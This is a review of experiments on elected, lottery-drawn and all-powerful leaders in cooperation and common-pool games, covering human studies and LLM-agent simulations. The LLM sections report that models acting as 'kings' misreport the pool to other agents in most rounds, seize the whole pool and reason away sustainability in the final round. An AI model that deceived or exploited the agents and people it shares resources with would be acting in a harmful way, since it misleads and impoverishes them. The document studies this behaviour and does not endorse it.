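Comparing elected leaders with leaders drawn by lot does not fully isolate the effect of the vote. In a group of five, a lottery picks the member the voters would have elected only one time in five. When it picks someone else, a difference in the harvest could come from either the person or the procedure.

Rules are easier to compare than people, because an experimenter can give the same rule to many groups, some by vote and some by decree. The comparison may still suffer from selection bias, because a group that votes for a catch limit probably contains more people who want one, and those people might have fished less anyway.

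Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, removed the bias by overriding some votes at random. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game between Ostrom's two herders. In each of ten rounds, group members played in pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other 60.

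The students then voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine in place, cooperating is the better reply to a partner who cooperates, by 50 points to 48, but defecting is still the better reply to a partner who defects. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperation pays only when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 0.94. The fine therefore works only among players who are nearly certain of one another.

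After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count a group's ballots. If it ignored them, it imposed the fine or left the game unchanged, again at random. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided it, and then played ten more rounds. This table shows how often players cooperated in the first of those rounds if their group had the fine:

| Player's own vote | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
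|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

Cooperation was 22 points higher in the voting groups than in the groups with an imposed fine (bottom row), and the vote accounts for about 18 of those points. The other 4 or so come from selection, because supporters of the fine made up 76% of players in the voting groups (first column) and only 52% in the groups with an imposed fine (second column). With the same mix of supporters and opponents as the voting groups, the groups with an imposed fine would have cooperated about 54% of the time. In that round, the vote's whole effect came from people who had wanted the fine.

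Learning from the result that others in their group also wanted to cooperate explained only about a fifth of the vote's effect on supporters. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in more sessions with 148 students, where they told some groups with an imposed fine that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters in these groups cooperated 62.5% of the time, compared with 58% when the fine was imposed without this information and 82% when the vote decided it.

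An even cleaner comparison uses groups that split two against two, where the computer broke the tie. Over the ten rounds after the vote, these groups cooperated 52% of the time if the fine came from their vote and 44% if it came from the computer. But only 11 tied groups had the fine, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Two of the same economists, Dal Bó and Foster, later wrote *The Democracy Effect* with Kamei. The paper confirmed the result from Brown with another statistical method, but found no such effect in a task where each person's pay depended only on their own effort. One possible reason is that a vote makes people more confident in one another, which would help little in such a task.

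Letting a group vote also has a drawback, because the group may reject a good rule. At Brown, 20 of the 38 groups whose ballots counted rejected the fine, and their members then cooperated only 17.5% of the time. Across all 38 groups, players cooperated in 43% of their choices in the first round after the vote, compared with 50% in the groups on which the computer imposed the fine. An authority that knew the right rule would have done slightly better by imposing it on everyone. Dannenberg and Gallier (2019), in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, reviewed 20 years of experiments in which participants could influence the rules of their game. Players in these experiments often failed to adopt a helpful rule and then did badly, so letting people choose is not always better than imposing a rule from outside.

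### An election or a lottery

The students at Brown voted on a rule and had no leader. Schories (2022), in *The Influence of Indirect Democracy and Leadership Choice on Cooperation*, adapted that experiment to compare leaders chosen by election and by lottery. The 280 participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, played in groups of four. The game was almost the same, but a lone cooperator earned 30 points instead of 10. With the fine, cooperating therefore earned more points on average than defecting if the partner's chance of cooperating was above about 83%.

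After ten rounds, all players privately said whether they wanted the fine. Half of the groups then elected a leader, knowing how often each member had cooperated but not what anyone had said about the fine. In the other half, the computer picked a leader at random. The leader's preference became the group's rule half of the time, and otherwise the computer chose the rule. In every group, all members learned what the leader had wanted, even if the computer had overruled it. The leader then played on as an ordinary member and never faced another election.

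The share of players who cooperated in the next round depended on who had made the decision:

| What happened | Elected leader | Randomly drawn leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brought in the fine | 85% | 80% |
| Computer brought in the fine | 69% | 80% |
| Leader refused the fine | 25% | 33% |
| Computer left the fine out | 56% | 68% |

A fine from an elected leader worked better than the same fine from the computer, but a fine from a randomly drawn leader did not. After adjusting for selection, Schories estimates the "democracy premium", the extra effect of the fine when the leader decided, at 47 points for elected leaders and 19 points for drawn leaders. The 19-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

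The 47-point premium exaggerates how much an elected leader can improve cooperation. It is based on the gap in cooperation between groups with the fine and groups without it, so it also grows when players cooperate less after a leader refuses the fine. Only about 16 of the 47 points come from higher cooperation when an elected leader chose the fine, and the other 31 come from the collapse in cooperation when an elected leader refused it. Followers apparently gave more weight to an elected leader's decision whether it was to use the fine or refuse it, which helps a group only if the leader chooses well.

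The difference between elected and drawn leaders is also uncertain. The two premiums have standard errors of about 16 and 22 points, so a gap of 28 points between them could arise by chance. Some of the figures are based on very few groups. For example, only three drawn leaders refused the fine and had their choice take effect.

The elections did not select especially cooperative people. In a questionnaire, 43% of the voters said they had picked someone who seemed cooperative, but the winners had cooperated in an average of only 2.5 of the first ten rounds, compared with 3.5 for the other members. The winners were no more likely than the others to want the fine. In the last ten rounds, elected leaders cooperated 5.8 times on average and leaders drawn by lot 6.3 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

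Any benefit of the election must therefore have come from the followers, and it didn't depend on whether a player's own candidate had won. Players who had opposed the fine cooperated 64% of the time if an elected leader introduced it and 40% if the computer did, whereas opponents at Brown had not initially responded to the vote. The groups in Hamburg resemble the Ugandan farmers, who paid more under elected monitors even though the monitors had not been generous.

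### Forest users in Ethiopia

An experiment published in 2017 made a similar comparison with a shared stock that could run out. The participants were 85 members of community forests in the Chilimo-Gaji area, about 100 km from Addis Ababa. They got about 40% of their income from the forest. They played in 17 groups of five and could not talk to one another.

Each group shared an imaginary forest of 101 trees. After each round, the remaining forest grew by 10%, up to the original 101 trees. Each player could cut up to ten trees a round, or fewer once the forest had shrunk below 51. At the end, the group split the value of the remaining trees equally. The sustainability threshold works out to about 1.8 trees per player per round, and the researchers advised a limit of two. Five players who always cut as much as possible would cut down the whole forest in three rounds.

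The groups first played ten rounds without a leader or a rule. They then received a new forest, heard about the two-tree limit and played another ten rounds under one of four arrangements. Five groups elected a leader by secret ballot, and three chose one by drawing numbered cards from a basket. The leader decided only whether to enforce the limit with inspections and fines, and then cut trees like everyone else. Four groups voted on enforcement directly, and the researchers imposed a decision on the other five.

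Enforcement was deliberately weak. An inspector checked one of the five players each round and fined that player two trees for each one cut above the limit. The average fine was therefore 0.4 trees per extra tree, so a selfish player would still have cut as many as possible.

The researchers measured each harvest as a share of the most a player could cut that round. Compared with the first game, this share fell by 39% in groups with an elected leader and by about the same amount in groups that voted on enforcement. In groups with a drawn leader, it rose by 16%, though this rise could be due to chance. Players kept to the limit 68% of the time under elected leaders and 45% under drawn ones. They kept to it 65% of the time if they had voted on enforcement and 55% if the researchers had decided for them.

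The difference again came from the followers, not the leaders. Only three of the 20 followers with an elected leader cut a larger share than in the first game, compared with ten of the 12 with a drawn leader. Most leaders of both kinds cut a smaller share than before (four of the five elected and two of the three drawn). The fines don't explain the difference, because groups that chose enforcement did no better than those that declined it.

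These are large effects from a very small experiment. The simplest tests treat each player as an independent observation, although players who share a forest react to one another's harvests. Treating each group as one observation leaves five groups with elected leaders and three with drawn ones. Even if all five groups with elected leaders had done better than the other three, a result that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 28, because there are only 56 ways to divide eight groups into five and three. The matching results for elected leaders and direct votes come from nine groups, too few to show that the two arrangements work equally well.

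The groups with drawn leaders had also harvested more in the first game, before they had leaders, mostly because of two especially heavy cutters. The researchers found the same pattern after leaving those two out and when they compared each player with his or her own behaviour in the first game, but neither check makes up for having only three groups.

Local history may have made the lottery look worse than it would elsewhere. The local Oromo people traditionally elect leaders every eight years. Landlords owned the forest under the Ethiopian emperor, and guards kept villagers out under the military government that followed. People therefore had reason to distrust anyone put in charge of the forest without their consent. The villagers also knew one another, and some elected people who were leaders in real life.

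### Advice to fishers in Indonesia

The same experiment can give different results even within one region. *Non-binding Restrictions, Cooperation, and Coral Reef Protection* (Gallier, Langbein and Vance, 2018) covers Indonesian fishing communities in three places where a conservation organisation planned to introduce territorial fishing rights. The working paper, *That's my Turf*, describes a game in which 695 people, in 139 groups of five, each chose between one and eight hours of fishing in each of ten rounds.

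A player who was already fishing x hours gained about 60 − 5x points from a little more fishing, measured per hour, but every hour also cost each of the five members 20 points through damage to the reef. The player's own net gain was therefore

60 − 5x − 20 = 40 − 5x,

which stays positive until x reaches 8. The whole group lost 100 points for each hour, more than any extra hour could earn. A selfish player would fish for eight hours, while the group would earn the most if everyone fished for one.

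Some groups decided without guidance. The others received a recommended number of hours each round, which nobody had to follow. In one version, all five members proposed a number and the median became the recommendation. In another, the experimenters randomly drew a new leader from the group each round, who gave the recommendation anonymously. In the third, an outside adviser always recommended one hour. No group elected a leader, so the experiment compares a vote on the advice with advice from one randomly drawn member.

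The first column of figures below gives the average number of hours people fished without guidance. The other columns give the change with each kind of advice, adjusted for differences among people and villages.

| Site | Hours without advice | Vote | Drawn leader | Outside adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjo | 4.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Liya | 4.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Bunaken | 4.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −1.7 |

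Only the effects of the vote and the outside adviser in Bunaken are statistically clear. A comparison without the adjustments also shows a small benefit from drawn leaders there.

The outside adviser had the largest effect in Bunaken, even though people did not follow the advice closely. Across the three sites, they fished about 2.6 hours more than the adviser recommended. They kept close to the recommendations from votes and leaders, but these averaged 3.9 hours after a vote and 4.3 from a leader. That was not far from what people fished without advice, so following the recommendations could do little to protect the reef.

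Experience of democracy doesn't explain the differences between the sites, because the Badjo communities did not respond to the vote even though local informants described their government as democratic. Bunaken differs from the other two sites in being less isolated, having a mixture of Muslims and Christians, and drawing its participants from 23 ethnic groups. With only three sites, Gallier and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered, if any.

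### Majorities and dictators

Liu and van der Heijden (2019), in *Majority rule or dictatorship?*, found no benefit from choosing rules democratically. They had 114 people at Tilburg University play a public goods game in 38 groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, every player received 20 tokens, and each token contributed to the common fund gave each of the three members half a token. A group earned 60 tokens a round if nobody contributed, and 90 if everyone contributed everything.

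Every three rounds, the group could buy any combination of three tools: a message board, a record of what each member had contributed, and the power to punish low contributors. In some groups, the majority decided. In others, the computer drew one member at the start to decide for the whole game, and in others still, the members took turns deciding. Liu and van der Heijden call these individuals fixed and rotating dictators, but they could choose only the tools and how to share their cost, not how much anyone contributed. The other members did not know who the dictators were.

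| Average per round | Majority vote | Fixed dictator | Rotating dictators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the group paid in | 42.0 | 49.7 | 41.3 |
| Group earnings after costs | 76.5 | 81.9 | 74.1 |

Groups with a fixed dictator did best on both measures. Their lead over groups with rotating dictators is unlikely to be due to chance, but their lead over groups using majority rule could be.

Liu and van der Heijden compared groups that had the same tools in the first round to see whether the way of choosing affected cooperation by itself. Groups without any tools contributed similar amounts, whoever had made the choice. Among groups with only the message board, those with a fixed dictator contributed more than those that had voted for the board. That comparison covers only ten groups, and it didn't randomly override votes as Dal Bó and colleagues did, so the groups may have differed in how many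 members wanted to talk.

The fixed dictators also changed the tools less often than the rotating ones did. Majorities were about as consistent as fixed dictators, despite a concern in voting theory that majority decisions on several issues may keep shifting. Liu and van der Heijden checked this by using the majority groups' ballots to work out what would have happened if one member had decided alone or if all three had taken turns. Majority rule and a single decision-maker were about equally stable, while taking turns produced more changes. The advantage of a fixed dictator is therefore an argument against rotating the job rather than against voting. Monthly elections might cause similar instability if the winner keeps changing, but a group can also re-elect the same person.

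### Why the results differ

The games differ in how much the players need to trust one another. At Brown and in Hamburg, the fine made cooperation worthwhile only for players who were confident their partners would cooperate too, so a vote that raised their confidence a little could have had a large effect. In Tilburg, a selfish player would keep every token no matter how much the others contributed, unless the group had bought the power to punish. But a selfish villager in Ethiopia would also have cut as many trees as possible, and votes still seemed to help there, so the type of game can explain only some of the disagreement.

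The studies also differ in whether people could identify their leader. The Ethiopian villagers saw whose card came out of the basket, and the players in Hamburg at least learned their leader's number. The dictators in Tilburg and the leaders in Indonesia were anonymous. People may resent taking orders from a leader chosen by luck, but they have less reason to resent someone they can't identify, especially in Tilburg, where every member had an equal chance of getting the job. This could explain why dictatorship did no harm in Tilburg, but it doesn't explain why a vote worked better than an anonymous leader's advice in Bunaken.

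The groups in Ethiopia and Indonesia also had different information. All the Ethiopian groups heard that two trees each was the right amount, so a vote or a leader only had to get people to respect that limit. The Indonesian groups that voted had to work out a good limit themselves, and they set it too high. The weak results in Badjo and Liya are therefore little evidence of whether a vote can get people to respect a strict limit.

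The results also depend on who is playing. The Indonesian groups played the same game with the same instructions, and people responded at one of the three sites. Schories cites an experiment in China in which people followed a rule more readily if it came from outside. Vollan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attribute this to a culture of obedience to authority. Similar laboratory experiments can also produce different results. Schories cites Sutter and colleagues, who used a method like the one at Brown and found that it made no significant difference whether the players' votes counted.

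Differences in games and samples probably explain much of the disagreement, but chance could also explain a good deal of it because some comparisons use so few groups. The evidence that voting makes followers more cooperative is promising but inconsistent. There is less evidence that voters choose better leaders, since elected leaders in Hamburg and Ethiopia behaved no better than those drawn by lot.

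A leader's character may still matter. In both places, the leader made one decision and then became an ordinary player again, so leaders had little chance to help or harm their groups. In Pittsburgh, where leaders set every member's payments, the groups that elected their least generous member did much worse.

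## How much power the leader holds

A leader's powers might affect a group more than whether the leader was elected. Testing this requires varying those powers while keeping the method of choosing the leader the same. Cox and colleagues did this with human players, assigning their roles at random. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted their game for LLM agents.

### One chance to take

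In the common-pool part of the human experiment, 36 groups of four students at two American universities each played once with a shared pool of $120. In nine groups, all four members decided at the same time and could take up to $30 each. In the other groups, one member decided last. In eight of them this was a boss with the same $30 limit, and in 19 it was a king with no limit. Cox and colleagues call the other three members of a king's group peasants.

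Even a king gains little by taking from the pool, because every $3 taken is worth only $1 to the taker. If the peasants have left $72 there, a king who takes it all earns $6 more than one who takes nothing, and each peasant loses $18.

Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups with no last mover. Groups with a king earned much less than either, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Peasants took $16.59 each on average, leaving $13.41 of their $30 allowance in the pool, so the king had about $70 to take from. Cox and colleagues report that kings took $18.16, but they plot this choice relative to the $30 limit that applied to everyone else, so the average king took about $48 ($30 plus $18.16), more than two-thirds of what remained. These averages imply that a group with a king earned about $55, compared with $120 if nobody had taken anything and $40 if the players had emptied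 the pool.

Peasants also took more than members of groups with no last mover, so some of the damage from the king's power occurred before the king made a decision. Peasants probably saw no point in restraint because they expected the king to take whatever they left.

Kings took much less in the matching public goods game, where they could take money that the others had paid into a fund. They took an average of $0.63 on the same scale, although the peasants were about as generous in both games. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity. A payment into an empty fund looks like a gift, which a king may want to return, but when the pool starts full, the king sees only what the peasants have removed. If this explanation is right, public goods experiments may understate how much a leader with the power to take would harm a fishery.

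The human kings had no next round, so they had no reason to save anything for later.

### The same powers over twelve rounds

In Borah's simulation, SovSim, the pool regrows and the game lasts for up to 12 rounds. If the pool holds P dollars and the four players take Z dollars between them, the next round starts with

min(120, 2(P − Z)).

A full pool therefore refills as long as the players take no more than $60 in all, or $15 each. If less than $12 remains after a harvest, the pool collapses. A player who takes z dollars in a round earns

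z/3 + (P − Z)/4,

as in the human game. The agents see a summary of earlier rounds but cannot talk to one another.

Borah tested 11 models, including some released in 2026, with the same model playing all four members of a group. Each model played five runs of each version of the game. The first version had no leader, the second had a boss and the third a king. In the last, the king also announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and could lie about it. This table covers all 11 models:

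| | No leader | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |
| Average fall in survival rate | – | 34.5% | 72.7% | 87.3% |
| Average survival time | 11.7 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Equality index for earnings | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The falls in the second row are measured against the same model's leaderless groups. For the six models in Borah's main comparison, the falls averaged 53.3% with a boss, 76.7% with a king and 86.7% with a king who could misreport. For the five models added as a check, they averaged 12%, 68% and 88%. The harm from a boss therefore depends heavily on which models play, but kings did great harm in both sets.

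The $30 limit made a large difference. Borah matched the boss and king runs of the six main models in 30 pairs. The pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 pairs and equally long in seven. Borah likens the limit to the graduated penalties among Ostrom's design principles, but SovSim prevents a larger harvest rather than punishing the boss for one. Fishers on a real lake would need some way to enforce such a limit.

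The 55 runs per version amount to fewer than 55 independent results. Borah used a setting that makes a model's answers as predictable as possible, and in several cases all five runs of a model ended identically, so together they provide little more evidence than a single run. Counting models is therefore safer than counting runs. Survival rates fell in five of the 11 models with a boss, in nine with a king and in all 11 with a king who could misreport.

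### Why would a selfish king ruin the pool?

A king that thinks ahead should preserve the pool, even if it cares only about itself. Suppose the three peasants take $12 each from a full pool, leaving $84. If the king takes all $84, it earns $28 and the game ends. If it takes $24 instead, it earns $8 from the harvest and $15 from its share of the remaining $60, or $23 in total, and the pool is full again in the next round. With just one more round to play, the king can earn $51 by taking $24 now and everything that is left in the next round.

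Many AI kings harvested without restraint. Those running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, took 96% of what the peasants had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round every time. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o-mini gave a sustainable harvest in every question of a separate test and its leaderless groups survived all 12 rounds. When Borah asked the six main models to choose between taking everything at once and a sustainable plan that would pay more over several rounds, each chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time.

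The instructions may have encouraged short-sightedness. They give each agent a formula for "this month" but set no goal of maximising its total over the year, whereas the fishers in GovSim had instructions to pursue income over many months. But SovSim's leaderless agents had the same formula and nearly always held back, so the wording cannot fully explain the short-sightedness.

The titles "king" and "peasant" might also affect the results, since a model trained on many stories about kings could imitate them. To check, Borah reran the king game with two models, replacing the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini's groups still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o's still survived in all five. The titles therefore made little difference for these two models, but Borah did not repeat the check with the other nine models or in the other versions of the game.

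### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as kings

GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, but its groups did far worse under a king. Both models' groups survived every run without a leader and every run with a boss. With a king, GPT-4o's groups still lasted all 12 rounds, while GPT-5's lasted 3.8 on average and never reached the end. When the king could misreport the pool, the averages fell to 8.0 rounds for GPT-4o and 2.8 for GPT-5.

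GPT-4o's kings typically took $15 to $20 a round while the peasants took about $12 each. That kept the total below $60, so the pool refilled. In the last round, the kings took about $75. "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability," one of them reasoned. The Tilburg team leaders also shared fairly for most of the game and then took everything near the end. A run counts as a success even if the players empty the pool in round 12, so GPT-4o's perfect survival rate shows that its kings preserved the pool until then, but it doesn't show that they were generous.

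GPT-5's groups failed partly because of the peasants. As a boss, GPT-5 took about $30 in every round, the most it was allowed, but the other three took only about $9 each, so the total stayed just below $60. As a king, it took less in the first round, an average of $25.80, but the others took $15.60 each, which brought the total to about $73. Borah had annotators read a sample of the agents' reasoning, and they found that many of GPT-5's peasants thought cooperation was futile under a king with no limit. Like the human peasants, they seem to have reacted to what the king could do.

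Human kings took about $48 on average, nearly three times the $17.40 that GPT-4o's kings took in the first round. Borah describes GPT-4o's kings as the most like human ones because the $17.40 is close to a human average of $18.16, but that average counts only what kings took beyond $30. Borah also reports $13.41 as the total that the human peasants left in the pool, when it is the amount each peasant left of a $30 allowance. The total must be at least $30, because three peasants can take at most $90 of the $120. Even with the right figures, the comparison is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o is kinder than people, since its kings had 11 more rounds to play and the human kings had none.

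### Equal earnings and lying kings

Borah applies the equality index to earnings rather than harvests. This makes the groups look more equal, because earnings include an equal share of what stays in the pool, however much each player has taken from it. GPT-5's bosses took about three times as much as each of the others, yet their groups scored 0.94 on the index.

A high score can also mean that everyone overharvested. Groups running on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.93 under a king because the peasants took almost as much as the king did, but their pools lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. Groups running on xAI's Grok-4.1 scored 0.25, the lowest possible score for four players, when the king could misreport the pool. The king took the entire $120 in the first round, and the peasants earned nothing.

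Kings usually lied when they could. Across the six main models, the announced figure was false in 108 of 115 rounds, and kings in five of the models tended to understate the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less. Lying shortened survival by only 0.7 rounds on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The equality index fell more clearly, from 0.89 to 0.79. Lying may therefore have done more to enrich the king than to hasten the collapse. But most pools collapsed early even under honest kings, so survival had little room to fall.

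### The power to take and the power to coordinate

SovSim's results are compatible with the benefits of leadership in AgentElect's lake scenario, where leaders could only propose quotas and report catches. A SovSim king has no duty to coordinate, and it cannot suggest a quota or stop a peasant from taking too much. Its instructions describe a "sovereign right" to the remaining pool, whereas AgentElect's leaders were instructed to keep the community alive and share the catch fairly.

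A SovSim leader also had hardly anything to improve, since leaderless groups survived in 52 of 55 runs. The regrowth rule probably helped them, because it was certain and every agent knew it. On the AgentElect lake, regrowth was uncertain and most leaderless groups failed, so a leader with a sensible plan could help a great deal.

The right to move last can even protect a pool if the last mover takes less to make up for the others' excess. In the groups using Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash, every peasant took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round. The king took less than its share in all but one round, and the pool lasted the full 12 rounds in every run. The king's restraint worked because it could see how much the others had taken.

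The Pittsburgh leaders could force everyone to pay, and their groups did very well, so great power is not always dangerous. One reason is that a selfish leader could do little damage there. Leaders who exempted only themselves from paying reduced their group's total earnings by about 3%. By contrast, a king who empties a pool in which the peasants have left $72 reduces the group's earnings from $88 to $40, a fall of more than half. The king has power over the stock itself, while the Pittsburgh leaders had power over what the others contributed, and most of the resulting gains still went to those others.

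Removing the $30 limit nearly halved the average survival time in SovSim, while electing leaders rather than fixing them lengthened survival on the AgentElect lake by 29%. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different games, models and instructions, so they don't show that a leader's powers matter more than an election. They do suggest that unlimited power to take can outweigh the benefits that elections have produced elsewhere.

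### A common fund that one member may seize

A leader with the power to take from the group can also do harm when there is no shared stock to run out. In *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game* (Camera, Charness and colleagues, 2025), 180 students at Chapman University in California played in 45 groups of four. In each round, every player had 10 points and could put any number of them into a common fund. In 15 groups, the experimenters always doubled the fund and split it equally. In the other 30, the computer picked one member at random as administrator, who saw the total and chose whether to invest it for everyone or keep it. If the fund held 16 points, investing it would give each member 8, while keeping it would give the administrator 16 and the others nothing.

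The experimenters described this choice in two ways. In the "share" groups, the default was for the administrator to keep the fund, and the administrator could choose to share it. In the "take" groups, the default was to invest the fund, and the administrator could choose to take it. All four members said what they would do if the computer picked them. The groups played 15 rounds, with these average results:

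| | No administrator | "Share" wording | "Take" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points paid in, out of 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Choices to invest the fund | – | 74% | 60% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 43% | 34% | 26% |

Administrators were more honest when keeping the money was the default, perhaps because sharing then felt generous. In the simplest comparison, only the "take" groups did clearly worse than groups without an administrator. The "share" groups also did clearly worse once Camera and colleagues adjusted for how cooperative the players had been before the game.

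Most administrators invested the fund instead of seizing it. For each extra point that the others paid in on average, an administrator was about 4 percentage points more likely to invest, even though there was then more to seize. Players responded to what administrators did, and in the "share" groups they paid in 4.7 points after an administrator had invested the fund and 2.9 after one had seized it.

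The Tilburg team leaders could also take everything, but their teams did better than teams without a leader. These leaders kept the job for all 15 rounds and could reward the people who worked, so they had a reputation to protect and a way to encourage effort. The administrators in Camera and colleagues' study changed by lottery and had to treat all contributors alike. The power to take everything can therefore lead to different results, depending on how long the leader stays and what other powers the leader has.

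### When power helps its holder keep it

A long time in office may restrain a leader, but this may not hold for leaders who can use their position to keep it. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied such leaders in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, with 288 people at Purdue University in Indiana. Participants played in sets of three, either as individuals or as pairs who made joint decisions. In each round, players chose either to cooperate or to take a safe option worth 60 points. If all three cooperated with equal power, each earned about 110 points. If only two cooperated, those two earned about 50 each, less than the safe option.

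The players who cooperated divided the proceeds according to their political power. After each round, everyone could spend points to gain power for the next. In half of the sessions, a player's new share of power equalled their share of the spending. In the others, the computer first multiplied each player's spending by their current power, which gave an advantage to players who already had more power.

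Suppose only two players compete, one with 60% of the power and the other with 40%, and each spends 10 points. Without the advantage, they would have equal power in the next round, but with it the split stays at 60 to 40, and the weaker player would have to spend 15 points for them to have equal power.

This advantage can destroy cooperation even if the strongest player wants it to continue. When all three players cooperate, they have about 214 points to divide, and each gives up about 20 points to cooperate. A player with less than about a tenth of the power therefore does better to play safe. Once that player drops out, the other two have only about 20 points to divide, roughly half of the 40 they give up between them, so they have good reason to stop too.

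Among individual players, cooperation was about 22 percentage points lower with the incumbency advantage. The drop was smaller among pairs, who cooperated less than individuals even without the advantage. As each game went on, cooperation fell towards zero with the advantage and declined more slowly without it.

Players in Rosokha and colleagues' study bought their power instead of being elected, and they had no common stock to exhaust. Still, the result is a reason to worry about elected leaders who can use what they gain in office to win the next vote. Voters may keep the formal right to remove such a leader but find it harder at each election. A fisher whose share keeps shrinking may also stop following the catch limit well before the next election.

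### The missing experiment: an elected king

None of the experiments here let a group elect a leader who could then take everything left in a shared stock. The Pittsburgh experiment had elected leaders but no shared stock that could run out, AgentElect's leaders had no special right to take from the stock, and the kings were not elected.

An election could keep the greediest members from becoming king. It could also make peasants more willing to harvest less, if they trusted a king they had chosen. That restraint might matter a lot for a model like GPT-5, whose peasants overharvested from the first round.

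Frequent elections need not make a king reckless. In the earlier example from SovSim, the king earned $23 a round by holding back and $28 once by taking everything. Suppose that the game has no set end, that the king cares only about earnings while in office, and that it wins each election with probability q. Holding back then earns an average of

23/(1 − q) dollars,

which is more than $28 if q is above about 0.18. The selfish leader who controlled the lake's whole catch needed a chance above one half. The SovSim king has more reason to be patient because it also earns a share of whatever it leaves in the pool.

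An experimenter could separate the effect of power from that of the vote by comparing groups led by an elected boss, a boss drawn by lot, an elected king and a king drawn by lot. Every group would share the same kind of regrowing pool and first play a few rounds without a leader, so that voters could see how much each candidate took. If elected kings preserved the pool nearly as well as elected bosses, while kings drawn by lot destroyed it, a good vote could make up for the lack of a limit. If both kinds of king destroyed it, the limit would matter more than the election. Camera and colleagues suggest a similar next step for their common fund, letting members see everyone's past contributions and vote for the administrator in every round.

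## Whether leaders make the group less equal

A leader who preserves the stock may still take more of it than anyone else, or let others do so. Faulkner and colleagues report that AgentElect's groups with elected leaders survived longer but shared the catch less evenly, which they call an "Equality Paradox". They cite GPT-4o's groups under the honest instruction, which scored 0.79 for equality with elected leaders and 0.97 with a fixed prosocial leader. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

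Both figures come from the equality index, so the higher one means a more equal group. They are labelled as Gini indices, which would mean the opposite, but a Gini coefficient for eight players can't exceed 0.875, and one of the figures is 0.97.

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader were more equal than groups with elected leaders and also lasted longer, for 5.80 cycles compared with 4.47, so the comparison doesn't show that groups must give up equality to survive longer. It is also a comparison between the best kind of fixed leader and the average of all groups with elections. In the same setting, groups with fixed leaders of all kinds averaged 0.85 for equality, and leaderless groups scored 0.76, slightly less than groups with elected leaders.

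### Equality on the lake

This table gives the equality index in all eight settings:

| Model, group size and instruction | Elected | Fixed | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
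| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Groups with elected leaders were less equal than leaderless groups in every GPT-4.1 setting, but more equal in every setting with the other two models. Groups with elected leaders were less equal than those with fixed leaders in seven of the eight settings.

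A leader doesn't have to make a group less equal. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader were more equal than leaderless groups in all eight settings, with an average equality score of 0.92 compared with 0.78. Such a leader may even out the catches by proposing the same quota for everyone.

### Equal shares of a ruined lake

A group can score high for equality on the index even if it collapses at once. GPT-4.1's leaderless groups of 20 emptied their lake in the first month of every run, yet scored 0.85 and 0.83. Groups with a fixed competitive leader also nearly always collapsed at once, and they averaged 0.78, higher than the groups with elected leaders.

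GPT-4o's competitive leaders show how this happens. Under the honest instruction, they tried to catch about 35 tons a cycle. If such a leader gets 35 of the lake's 100 tons and the other seven fishers split the rest, each of them gets about 9.3 tons and the index is 0.78, which matches these groups' score. The leader caught nearly four times as much as anyone else, but everyone else caught a lot too. Restraint by only some fishers can lower the index, because it widens the gap between them and the greedy ones relative to what they catch.

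For the same reason, small catches can make a group look unequal. Gemini's honest leaderless groups caught only about 2.4 tons per fisher each cycle, compared with 4.6 in groups with elections. If half the fishers in each group took 2 tons more per cycle than the other half, the index would be 0.79 in the leaderless group and 0.89 in the group with elections. This could explain part of the difference between Gemini's scores of 0.65 and 0.86.

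Multiplying the total harvest by the index gives a rough measure of both the size of the catch and how evenly the group shares it. Averaged over the eight settings, the result is about 130 tons for groups with elected leaders, 127 for groups with fixed leaders and 93 for leaderless groups. On this measure, groups with elected leaders do no worse than those with fixed leaders, and both do much better than leaderless groups.

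### Candidates who lose but keep fishing

The losing candidates, who stay on the lake, can also lower the index. Faulkner and colleagues attribute the lower equality to the mix of personalities in groups with elections, since competitive candidates take a lot and altruists sometimes take hardly anything.

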